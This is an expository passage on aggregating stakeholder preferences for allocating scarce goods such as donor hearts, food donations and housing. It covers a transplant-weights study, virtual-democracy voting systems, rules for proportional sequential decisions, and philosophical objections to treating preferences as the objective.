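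### Learning 26 people's priorities for heart transplants

The heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues carries out the whole procedure, from questions to an average to a policy. The researchers asked about results for the whole system because they wanted to learn people's goals and leave the choice of means to the software. Each result consisted of six outcomes:

| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
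|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance a heart travels (less is better) | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

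Waiting-list survival covers only patients who do not get a heart. Socio-economically disadvantaged patients come from communities that score at least 80 on an index of distress. Biologically disadvantaged patients have blood type O or antibodies that rule out more than half of donors. In one comparison, option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients. Respondents could choose A or B, or say it was too close to call.

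To choose its questions, the software starts with every possible set of six weights and finds a central one. It then creates two results that a person with those central weights would like equally, and that differ in the direction where it is most uncertain. The respondent's answer rules out the weights on one side, apart from a small allowance for error, and the software repeats the process with the remaining weights, for up to 30 questions.

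If too many possible weights remain, the software uses a list of several million hypothetical results. Each has six scores whose squares add up to 1, so the results differ only in their mix of outcomes. The scores in a person's favourite result are in the same proportions as her weights, so finding that result reveals her weights. With only two outcomes, for example, someone who weights them 3 to 4 would like scores of 0.6 and 0.8 best. The software deletes every result that her earlier answers rule out, then asks her to compare results from a random sample of the rest until it can rank the sample. It uses that ranking to find and delete other results that cannot be her favourite. When only a few are left, she compares them directly.

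The cutting phase is fast but can stall before it reaches a precise answer. The sieving phase always finishes, but it needed over 100 questions when the researchers simulated it alone at high precision. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, if people answer without error, combining the phases finds the weights to any chosen accuracy, and the expected number of questions grows only a little faster than the square of the number of outcomes. In simulations with noisy answers, the combined method's error was 30% lower than that of a rival that needed about as few questions.

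The 26 respondents answered about 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after eight questions on average. If people who found the trade-offs confusing or offensive were more likely to quit, the averages will under-represent them. Of those who finished, 14 had doctorates, 15 lived in the north-eastern United States and one lived in the South. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the US has about 26 large heart transplant centres, but the matching number does not make the respondents similar to the people who run those centres.

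To test the learned weights, the researchers asked everyone ten more random questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 where the respondent had no clear preference. That is well above guessing, but one in five predictions was still wrong even when the preference was clear. The 80.0% rises to 93.6% if one forgives mistakes where the model put the two options within 0.1 of each other.

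The researchers also tested whether a language model could predict choices better than the linear model by using people's written reasons. For the 13 respondents who had explained at least one choice, the linear model predicted 82.3% of test answers. Three language models, given the earlier answers and explanations, predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%. When they were also given the linear model's prediction, the best reached 79.2%. This suggests that the linear model lost little by leaving out the explanations. However, the final gap was only four of 130 answers, so the comparison does not prove that people's preferences are linear, and a stronger language model might close it.

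The mean weights can only be interpreted with the ranges in the table. The weight of 0.37 on life years is for a change from 5 to 22 years, so one extra year per donor is worth about 0.022, the same as 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival or about 540 miles of travel. For biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation is larger than the mean of 0.10. This suggests that a few respondents cared a great deal about this outcome and many hardly at all, so the mean may describe almost nobody's view.

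### What the simulated policy achieved

Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged weights to design a new allocation policy. They first calculated the hindsight optimum for January to March 2019, which is the best allocation possible for someone who knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without this foresight, and tested it in a simulator on records from April to December. They compared it with current policy, which sorts patients into 68 priority tiers, and with a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to whoever is predicted to gain the most life years.

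| Monthly average | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant rate within one year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
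| Miles travelled per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the averaged weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

About 90% of the optimised policy's gain over current policy comes from life years, which are estimated with statistical survival models. If a policy picks patients using the same estimates that the simulator uses to score it, any error that overstates the life years a patient would gain will raise both her priority and the policy's score. A simulated doubling of life years might therefore be a smaller gain in real hospitals.

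The greedy rule reaches 0.92 without using anyone's survey answers. The survey's contribution is clearer in the individual outcomes. Compared with the greedy rule, the optimised policy yields about a tenth of a life year less per donor, but it raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for socio-economically disadvantaged patients and by 3.3 points for biologically disadvantaged ones.

A ratio of 0.95 in the bottom row means that the policy did nearly as well as possible on a scale made from 26 people's answers. It is not evidence that patients, surgeons or the public would approve of the policy. The people who wrote the current rules were also not trying to score well on this scale.

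The ratios also depend on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. The utilities in the table are consistent with a calculation that subtracts points for distance. If distance instead ran from 0 to 1 like the other outcomes, the score for current policy would rise from 0.66 to 0.69 even though no patient's outcome changed. A fairer summary is the share of the gap between current policy and the hindsight optimum that each alternative closes, because moving the zero does not affect it. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap and the greedy rule closes 77%.

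The case against current policy does not depend much on who answered the survey. The optimised policy did better on five of the six outcomes, and a person who otherwise shared the average priorities would prefer the current rules only if she put more than half of her total weight on distance. If the simulator is roughly right, most groups of respondents would probably have favoured the change.

Distance is the exception, since hearts travelled 731 miles on average under the optimised policy, a fifth further than under current policy. A donor heart lasts less than four hours without a blood supply, so longer trips increase the risk of wasting it or of the transplant failing. Because distance had an average weight of 0.04, the extra 121 miles lowered the policy's utility by only 0.005. Surgeons who have turned down a heart because it arrived too late might have given distance more weight than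 the members of academic communities did. The hindsight optimum gained almost as many life years with trips of only 322 miles, so in principle the system could gain life years without longer trips.

### Whose intensity counts

Zilberstein and colleagues describe their average as maximising welfare. Here welfare means how satisfied the 26 respondents would be with the transplant system, not how much patients benefit. The average also depends on how each person's weights are scaled. In an appendix, they scale each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1 before averaging, and mention that the weights themselves could be made to add up to 1 instead.

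How each person's weights are scaled makes no difference for a single person, but it can change an average a lot. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another cares equally about all six outcomes. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weight on life years is 0.58. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, the second respondent has a weight of 0.41 on every outcome, or 2.45 in total, while the first still has a total of 1. After averaging these weights and rescaling the average to add up to 1, the weight on life years is only 0.41, because the second method gives more influence to people who care about many outcomes.

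The same problem can change which housing policy wins. Suppose the city rescales each stakeholder's ratings so that her least favourite policy gets 0 and her favourite gets 1. For the three who prefer A, the scores become 1 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. For the other two, the scores become 0, 0.9 and 1. The averages are now 0.60 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.40 for C, so A wins instead of B.

On the raw scale, moving from B to A raises the majority's total by 120 points and lowers the minority's by 180. After rescaling, the same move raises the majority's total by 2 points and lowers the minority's by 1.8. The three stakeholders in the majority never rated anything above 60, so rescaling stretches their ratings to fill the whole range.

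Using raw ratings assumes that a point means the same to everyone. If so, the three have less at stake than the other two and should have less influence, but they may just avoid giving high marks. Rescaling assumes that the gap between the best and worst policy matters equally to everyone. This keeps people who use only a small part of the scale from losing influence, but it hides real differences in what people stand to lose. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

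Another problem with rescaling is that a policy nobody can adopt can decide the result. Suppose the survey had included a fourth policy that the three rated 100 and the other two rated 0, and the city's lawyers then ruled it out. If the city keeps the scores it calculated with all four policies, the three stakeholders' scores for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and B wins. If it recalculates the scores without the fourth policy, A wins.

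Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, agreed that nobody can add utilities in different units. The zero points do not matter, because giving one person 50 extra points for every policy raises all the averages equally. The units do matter, and to set them someone has to judge whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Harsanyi thought that people make such judgements all the time, such as when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. His method was to estimate how much a person with given tastes, upbringing and experience would get out of a given situation. He expected mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but said that these did not make the judgements meaningless.

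He was also fairly confident about comparing the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, and housing fits his view well. Most people would agree that a winter on the street is worse than a long bus ride, whatever numbers the two people wrote on a form. A city could use such judgements to anchor its scale, for example by telling everyone that 0 means sleeping outside and 100 means a secure home near work and family. This would not stop people from exaggerating. It also assumes that the difference between 0 and 100 matters equally to everyone, but stakeholders can understand and dispute that assumption.

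The right scale also depends on what the stakeholders were rating. If the five stakeholders were describing how each policy would affect their own lives, rescaling discards the differences in stakes that were the reason for averaging, and the city should try to keep them. If they were judging what is fair to other people, as the heart study's respondents were, it is hard to see why stronger feelings should give someone more influence, and equal scales look better. The city therefore needs to know which question its stakeholders were answering before it can say whether A or B won.

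## The view that learned models of stakeholders should vote

The city ran into trouble with scales because it treated the stakeholders' ratings as amounts to add up. It could instead use only each person's ranking of the policies and hold a vote. Three stakeholders rank A (most urgent first) above B (greatest expected benefit) and B above C (longest wait), and the other two have the reverse order. The Borda count gives a policy 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. A gets 6 points, B gets 5 and C gets 4, so A wins. A stakeholder who writes higher or lower numbers on the form but keeps the same order doesn't change the result.

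Virtual democracy extends this idea to decisions that come up too often for people to vote on. Designers ask each stakeholder questions, fit a model of her preferences to the answers, and let the models vote on every new decision. For housing, the models would probably rank the applicants for each vacant flat, so the stakeholders might never vote on a general policy.

### The case for voting by proxy

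With a vote, the city doesn't have to decide whether one person's 60 means the same as another's, but the Borda count still imposes a scale, because each step down anyone's ranking lowers an option's score by one point. The two stakeholders in the minority saw little difference between C and B and a huge one between B and A, yet both gaps counted as one point. The result also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose the city adds a policy D that all five stakeholders rank just below B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B now gets 10 and A gets 9, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that rules based on rankings can avoid this only by giving up some other reasonable property.

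Voting also keeps each person's preferences separate. An average of everyone's weights may match no one's, as was probably the case for the heart study's weight on biologically disadvantaged patients. When models vote, the city can look up how each one ranked the applicants, and a stakeholder who objects to a vote in her name can ask the designers to correct her model.

Perhaps the best argument is the practical one that most people will not vote on thousands of questions. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, notes that when Madrid held an online vote on renovating one of its most important squares, only 8% of eligible voters took part. Grandi proposes "voting avatars", programs that learn citizens' views and vote on their behalf in far more decisions than they could follow. But an avatar would have to explain its votes in a way its owner understood, and data on how everyone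 is likely to vote would be useful to anyone hoping to buy or sway votes.

### A system built from 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried the idea on a very large scale in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They studied self-driving cars rather than allocation, but a later project on donated food used their method of modelling voters.

The data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas in a session. In each one, a car's brakes have failed and the visitor chooses which of two groups it should spare. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, which covered whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. In total, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each.

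The next step was to learn a model of each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that a voter's utility for an outcome x is a weighted sum of its features plus some random noise. The chance that she prefers x to another outcome z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is her set of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If her weights put the two outcomes level, she picks x half the time, and if they put x one unit ahead, she picks it 84% of the time. The software looks for the β that makes her actual answers most likely. In a test with 20 simulated voters, ten features and five options, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter produced the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. Fourteen answers about 23 features are therefore not much to go on, as the researchers acknowledge, though they expected many of the errors to cancel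 out across so many people.

The researchers averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters' models into a single summary model, because a car about to crash has no time to run each one.

To turn this model into a decision, Noothigattu and colleagues introduced a concept called swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, if 30% of voters rank three options a, b, c, then no more than 30% may rank them b, a, c. They prove that, among votes generated by the summary model, the option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others. They also prove that this option wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse because it moved up someone's ranking. The Borda count, plurality voting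 and many other familiar rules meet these conditions. The car can therefore choose without counting votes, by multiplying each option's features by the average weights and picking the option with the highest total.

### Why averaging the models is not a vote

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) proves similar results with less demanding definitions of dominance. It suggests that, since so many rules pick the same winner, a designer can justify a decision by citing the good properties of all of them. This seems too generous, because the votes in these theorems come from the summary model, so they belong to imaginary people who all have the same weights and differ only by random noise. Every sensible rule unsurprisingly gives the same answer for such a population, but the rules can disagree for the real voters,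 who have different weights.

Averaging the weights also turns virtual democracy back into the utilitarian method, which chose B from the raw housing ratings, whereas the Borda count chooses A. It brings back the problem of scale too, in a form that is harder to notice. Because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, a person who answers consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, and so has more influence on the average.

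In the Moral Machine data, the shortcut made little difference. Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices in 3,000 test cases with the results of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. But many randomly generated dilemmas probably have an answer that most people accept, so an average over all cases cannot show whether the methods still agree when large groups of voters disagree.

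Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, model a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights, and calculate how often decisions based on the average weights match the smaller group's preference when the two groups conflict. This depends on the angle between the two sets of weights, which is larger when the groups disagree more. In their model, a minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of disputes when the angle is 90 degrees, but in only about 13% when it is 150 degrees. The majority can win more often by exaggerating its reported weights until the average matches its true ones. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

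This is a fair criticism of averaging, but it does not help the case for voting. If the same two groups voted on each pair of options, the 30% minority would lose every dispute even when everyone was honest.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) kept the individual models and let them vote. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, it calls the organisation, a dispatcher chooses a charity, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips can leave poorer neighbourhoods with less.

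Lee and colleagues built models of 23 participants. Three were the staff who oversaw the matching, eight worked for recipient organisations, six worked for donors and six were volunteers (a couple who answered together count as one). All but one of these people were white. They did not model the charities' clients, and relied on charity staff to speak for them.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary charities should get a donation. The charities differed in travel time, number of clients, local income, poverty and access to food, and in how recently and how often they had received donations. Some questions also varied the type of food. Software then fitted the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues had used. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, deciding how many points each factor should earn, and 13 answered another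 50 to 100 questions afterwards to retrain their models.

To choose between the two models, participants answered 50 new comparisons, looked at unlabelled graphs of both models, and reviewed every case in which the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's. Across the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers, with a range of 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rules matched an average of 78%. Ten participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One man preferred his rule, which matched 76% of his answers, to the learned model, which matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from reactions to cases.

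Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought this should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Members of each group shared its votes equally, so out of every 100 votes a staff member's model had about 15 and a donor's had fewer than 2. Participants gave staff the most weight because staff knew the whole operation. Even the donors ranked themselves last or joint last, since their involvement ended when the food left the building.

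When a donation came in, every model ranked all the eligible charities. With 300 charities, a first place was worth 299 points for each vote the model held, a second place 298, and so on. The software added up the points in about five seconds and showed the dispatcher the top twelve charities, with each one's score and its average rank in each group. The dispatcher then made the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. They compared the charities the dispatchers had chosen with those the voting models would have chosen.

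| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Gini coefficient (0 is equal, 100 is one charity getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median local poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median local household income | $42,255 | $40,275 |
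| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting models spread food more widely, sent more of it to poor areas and did not lengthen the trips. These are good results, but they come from a simulation. It excluded charities that were about to close or could not handle a type of food, but it could not exclude those that would have turned a donation down. Spreading the food is also easy. Choosing charities at random spread it more equally than the vote did, with a Gini coefficient of 32, though it did nothing to favour poorer areas. The researchers did not test an average of the 23 models or a sensible points system written by the staff. Either might have done just as well, so the table is evidence for using some consistent rule rather than for voting in particular.

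The case for voting therefore rests more on what the participants thought of it. They all said that the organisation's openness and its effort to include several groups had increased their trust and their sense that the algorithm was fair. Five liked that the Borda count gave every charity a score, and four described it as democratic. Eight came to see the organisation more favourably, some because they had discovered how hard the decisions were. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that some volunteers' models gave just as much weight to need.

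Not everyone was reassured. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food. Seven participants wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often contained none of these first choices. This is a normal result of the Borda count, which rewards options that many voters rank fairly high. These opinions also came from people who had volunteered for the study and were talking to the team that built the system. One donor said he trusted the algorithm because he had come to know the researchers.

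Lee and colleagues connected the tool to the software that 412 Food Rescue already used, and planned to put it into operation next. There is little sign that this led to lasting use. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) groups it with prototypes for self-driving cars and kidney exchanges as "proof-of-concept" systems, and the March 2025 revision keeps that description. Procaccia, one of the system's designers, discussed it in a Harvard lecture, *Social Choice and AI* (2026), and the only results he gave for its allocations were still those from the historical data.

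### What happens when the models guess wrong

On average, the learned models in the food project mispredicted about one answer in six. In a system like this, many of the votes may therefore be slightly wrong. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looked for voting rules that would probably give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

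A standard way to describe the errors is the Mallows model, which Procaccia uses to explain the result. If a voter's true ranking is π, the chance of predicting the ranking σ is proportional to

φ^d(σ, π)

where d(σ, π) is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. When φ is close to 0, the predictions are nearly perfect. When it is 1, every ranking is equally likely and the predictions are worthless. In between, small mistakes are more common than large ones.

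Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to prediction errors. As Procaccia puts it informally, if two options have clearly different Borda scores on the true rankings, the errors are unlikely to reverse their order. Kahng and colleagues also prove that a large family of other rules, called pairwise-majority consistent rules, lacks this robustness. If the majority preferences between every pair of options fit together into a single ranking, these rules return that ranking.

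In the following invented example, the models' errors change the winner of a majority vote but not of a Borda count. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters rank charity A one place above charity B, and the other 45 rank B ten places above A. A majority prefers A. Suppose also that the models reverse neighbouring charities a fifth of the time but almost never reverse charities ten places apart. Of the 55 votes for A, 11 switch to B, and hardly any switch the other way. The predicted vote is 56 to 44 for B, and surveying more people of the same kinds would not correct it. Under the Borda count, B leads A by 395 points on the true rankings, because 45 voters each give B 10 points more than A and 55 each give it 1 point less. Reversing a few neighbours barely affects that lead, so B wins on both the true and the predicted rankings.

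The example also shows the argument's limits. The Borda count gives a stable answer, but most of the voters would have picked the other charity. Someone who thinks majorities should decide could reasonably prefer to collect more data and improve the models rather than change the rule.

The best rule also depends on whether the votes are all imperfect estimates of one correct ranking. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, studies the case where they are. Pairwise-majority consistent rules then do very well, and the number of votes they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Such rules might suit a panel of doctors estimating which patients will live longest. Stakeholders who disagree about whether need matters more than waiting time have no single correct ranking to recover, so Kahng and colleagues' result fits them better.

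Even then, the Mallows model treats errors as random. If the designers leave out a factor that everyone cares about, such as whether a charity has a refrigerator, every model will be wrong in the same direction, and the Borda count will not correct the mistake.

### When the same majority always wins

If the city let its five stakeholders' models choose a policy separately for each vacant flat, A would win every vote. Chandak and colleagues point out that, under ordinary voting, a bloc of 51% that always agrees can decide 100% of the cases. The Borda count can reduce the bloc's control when there are many options, because an option loses many points if the minority ranks it last, but it guarantees the minority nothing.

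Their answer is to judge the whole sequence of decisions instead of each one separately. If 40% of the voters always agree with one another, at least 40% of the decisions should be ones they approve of. If they agree in only half of the cases, that share falls to about 20%. To keep the rules simple, each voter says only which options she approves of.

One rule that works this way adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in the 1890s. Every decision carries a load of 1, and the rule divides it among people who approve of the decision. It always picks the option that keeps the largest load on any of its supporters as low as possible, so people who have won often have to wait. Suppose the three stakeholders in the majority approve only of policy A and the other two approve only of policy C. The first five flats then go as follows:

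| Flat | Load on each supporter if A wins | Load on each supporter if C wins | Policy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | C |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | A |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A (after a tie) |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | C |

After five flats, everyone has a load of 1 and the cycle can start again. The majority has decided three flats and the minority two, in proportion to their numbers.

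Chandak and colleagues study two other rules. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same budget and makes the supporters of each decision pay for it. Over ten flats it would also produce six decisions for A and four for C, but it would use A for the first six flats and C for the last four. It also needs to know from the start how many flats there will be. Proportional Approval Voting looks at all the decisions together and gives each voter a score of

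1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

where k is the number of decisions she approves of. It then maximises the total of these scores. Each extra success adds less than the one before, so giving the majority everything is wasteful. With ten flats, using A every time scores 8.8, while six for A and four for C scores 11.5, the highest possible total.

Proportional Approval Voting offers groups the strongest guarantee, but an agency could use it only if it knew every case in advance. Phragmén's rule suits flats and food donations better because it decides each case as it arrives. Its guarantee is weaker. The required number of decisions will each have the approval of someone in the group, though not necessarily the same person each time.

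Chandak and colleagues tested how much this matters on the Moral Machine data. They trained one model for each of 197 countries and let the models vote in 100 rounds, each with 100 options. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. The single model made the same choice as ordinary approval voting in 84% of rounds, so balanced training data did not stop it from following the most common view. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and did more for the less satisfied countries. But the researchers deliberately picked options on which countries disagreed, because the models usually had very similar preferences over randomly chosen options. They also measured satisfaction using the models' predictions rather than by asking people.

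In a separate test on ballots from US elections in California and Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting made voters' satisfaction more equal and barely lowered the average. This is encouraging for agencies that fear a large loss of efficiency, but electing officials is quite different from allocating flats.

These rules treat every decision as equally important, so a minority could get its 40% of decisions in cases it hardly cares about and lose the few that matter to it. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the rules so that voters can give some issues more weight or report utilities, but that would bring back the question of how to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

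In allocation, the rules may also not be fair to the applicants, even though they are fair to the voters. In the housing example, an applicant in urgent need could miss the second flat because it was the minority's turn, while someone with the same needs got the third. The city could reduce this arbitrariness by announcing in advance that 60% of flats will go to the most urgent cases and 40% to those who have waited longest. Applicants' results would still depend on which flat fell vacant, but they would know the shares and could argue about them.

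## The view that preferences are not enough to settle the objective

Suppose the city announces that 60% of its flats will go to the most urgent cases and 40% to the longest waits, and all five stakeholders agree that it counted their votes correctly. An applicant who missed out could still object to the preferences behind those votes. One stakeholder may have favoured long waits because she wanted to keep newcomers out of her building. Another may have asked for little because he had stopped expecting more. And none of the five had to explain their rankings to the applicants who missed out.

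Critics of aggregation think a better formula cannot solve such problems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters and should not be the target. They distinguish between what a person wants for her own welfare, what she thinks best overall, and her elicited preferences, which are the answers a particular method collects. A city that averages survey answers can mistake the result for total welfare or for a moral verdict. Using preferences in place of values seems to be common in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that most of 94 papers on fitting AI systems to human values never defined values and relied on preferences instead.

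### Preferences that should not count

As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued in 1977 that equal respect means ignoring external preferences, because including them counts some people twice.

Suppose Ana would gain 80 points from a flat and Ben would gain 60. Three neighbours gain nothing either way, but each prefers Ben by 10 points because he shares their religion. Adding these preferences gives Ben 90 points to Ana's 80, so he gets the flat. His claim has counted once for what the flat would do for him and again for how much the neighbours like people of his faith.

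When Dworkin made a similar argument in The New York Review of Books, a lawyer named Michael Winger wrote in to object that the case for welfare programmes, or for any charity, also depends on external preferences. If the neighbours had favoured Ana because she was sleeping in her car, Dworkin's rule would have excluded their sympathy too.

The objection is a particular problem for allocation systems, because many of the preferences their designers collect are external. The 26 people in the heart transplant study were judging a system for other people, so the rule would exclude almost all of their answers. The rule makes more sense for an agency that claims to add up what people stand to gain. An agency that asks what is fair wants opinions about other people, so it has to sort those opinions by content, keeping the ones based on need and dropping the ones based on contempt. Chang (2000),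 in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses this kind of filtering as "laundering" preferences. The filtering requires a moral judgement that no survey can supply, and a ranking alone doesn't show the motive behind it.

Deprivation creates a different problem, because people may stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster named this problem after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if their wants adjust in this way. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, add that someone living under severe oppression may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to know what it would be like.

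Suppose Rosa has slept outside for ten years and rates a hostel bed at 70 and a flat at 80. Tom, who lost his house last month, rates them at 10 and 80. Moving from the hostel to the flat adds 10 points for Rosa and 70 for Tom, so a system that maximises total utility gives Tom the flat. Rosa's low expectations count against her, and a more accurate survey would not correct for them.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would look instead at capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. For housing, that might include sleeping safely, storing medicine and having visitors. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, but Sen thought no fixed list could cover what different people need. An agency that took this approach would still have to decide how to weigh safety against privacy, and it would probably want to ask tenants.

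The best evidence that circumstances distort stated preferences in a real allocation system comes from schools. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied school assignment in San Francisco. From 2011, families there ranked the city's public schools, and an algorithm satisfied those rankings as far as places allowed. Parents could choose among 72 elementary schools, but many did not have time to research them, and families without a car could not use schools that no bus served. White, better-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a few schools, which often had more white, better-off pupils.

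The district had hoped the system would make classrooms more diverse and give children fairer access to good schools. It did neither, largely because families' preferences were divided by race and income. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system. An advisory council of African American parents had asked for good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children could get a decent education without leaving their area. Parents could not ask for this by ranking existing schools.

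Discounting preferences is also risky, because an official who decides that poor people's answers merely reflect deprivation can ignore the people this argument is supposed to protect. A policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that a shared shelter can be wrong for someone who has spent a long time in jail, because it brings the experience back. An outsider might see that person's refusal as self-defeating, even though it is well informed. It is safer to stop using Rosa's low rating to measure how much she needs a flat, but still listen to her about which flat she wants.

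### Limits set by rights and law

In 1945, according to Dworkin's essay in The New York Review of Books, the University of Texas Law School rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed only white students to attend. The Supreme Court held that the law violated his right to the equal protection of the laws. Texas legislators presumably thought voters supported the law, but its popularity was irrelevant. The same constitutional clause binds a city's housing department, so the city could not count race against black applicants even if every surveyed resident wanted it to.

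It is harder to decide which criteria rights exclude. Dworkin compared Sweatt with DeFunis, whom the University of Washington's law school rejected in 1970, although his marks would have got him in if he had belonged to one of several minority groups. According to *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, Dworkin defended the Washington policy by pointing to its aim of a more equal community, the insult that wrongful discrimination inflicts, and the illegitimate preferences behind such discrimination. Many people who agree with him about Sweatt disagree with him about DeFunis. A housing agency can't determine from a general right to equality whether it may correct for past discrimination by equalising results between racial groups.

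Law can also exclude people whom an agency would like to help. Policymakers in Los Angeles told Johnston and colleagues that undocumented people cannot receive permanent supportive housing, however great their need. A state law had also excluded Sweatt. Legal limits and moral rights therefore need separate treatment. An agency must obey legal limits while they are in force, but obeying them does not show that its objective is just.

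Rights can conflict even with the mildest assumption behind averaging, the Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer whatever everyone prefers. In an example of Sen's, which Sen and Williams mention briefly, Mr A does not want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. Ms B would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Mr A had to. If each of them decides what to read, Ms B reads the book and Mr A doesn't, though both would have preferred that Mr A read it and Ms B didn't. Anyone who thinks that people should choose their own reading must therefore accept an outcome that both of them like less, and so must give up the Pareto condition, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes.

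Utilitarians have tried to accommodate this by adjusting preferences before adding them up. In the same volume, the economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring some of the effects that other people's choices have on us, such as Mr A's distress about Ms B's reading. Peter Hammond, another economist, redefines utility to take account of rights and admits that the result "may bear little relation to individual preferences". These adjustments may well produce good decisions, but someone has to make the important moral choices before adding up the preferences, so the sum can't justify those choices.

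### Reasons as well as totals

Deliberation theorists object that surveys record people's preferences as if they were fixed, using numbers or rankings without the reasons behind them. They think a legitimate decision comes from a small group, often a random sample of the public, that hears evidence, questions experts and argues about the options. Participants can change their minds, and those who lose at least hear why.

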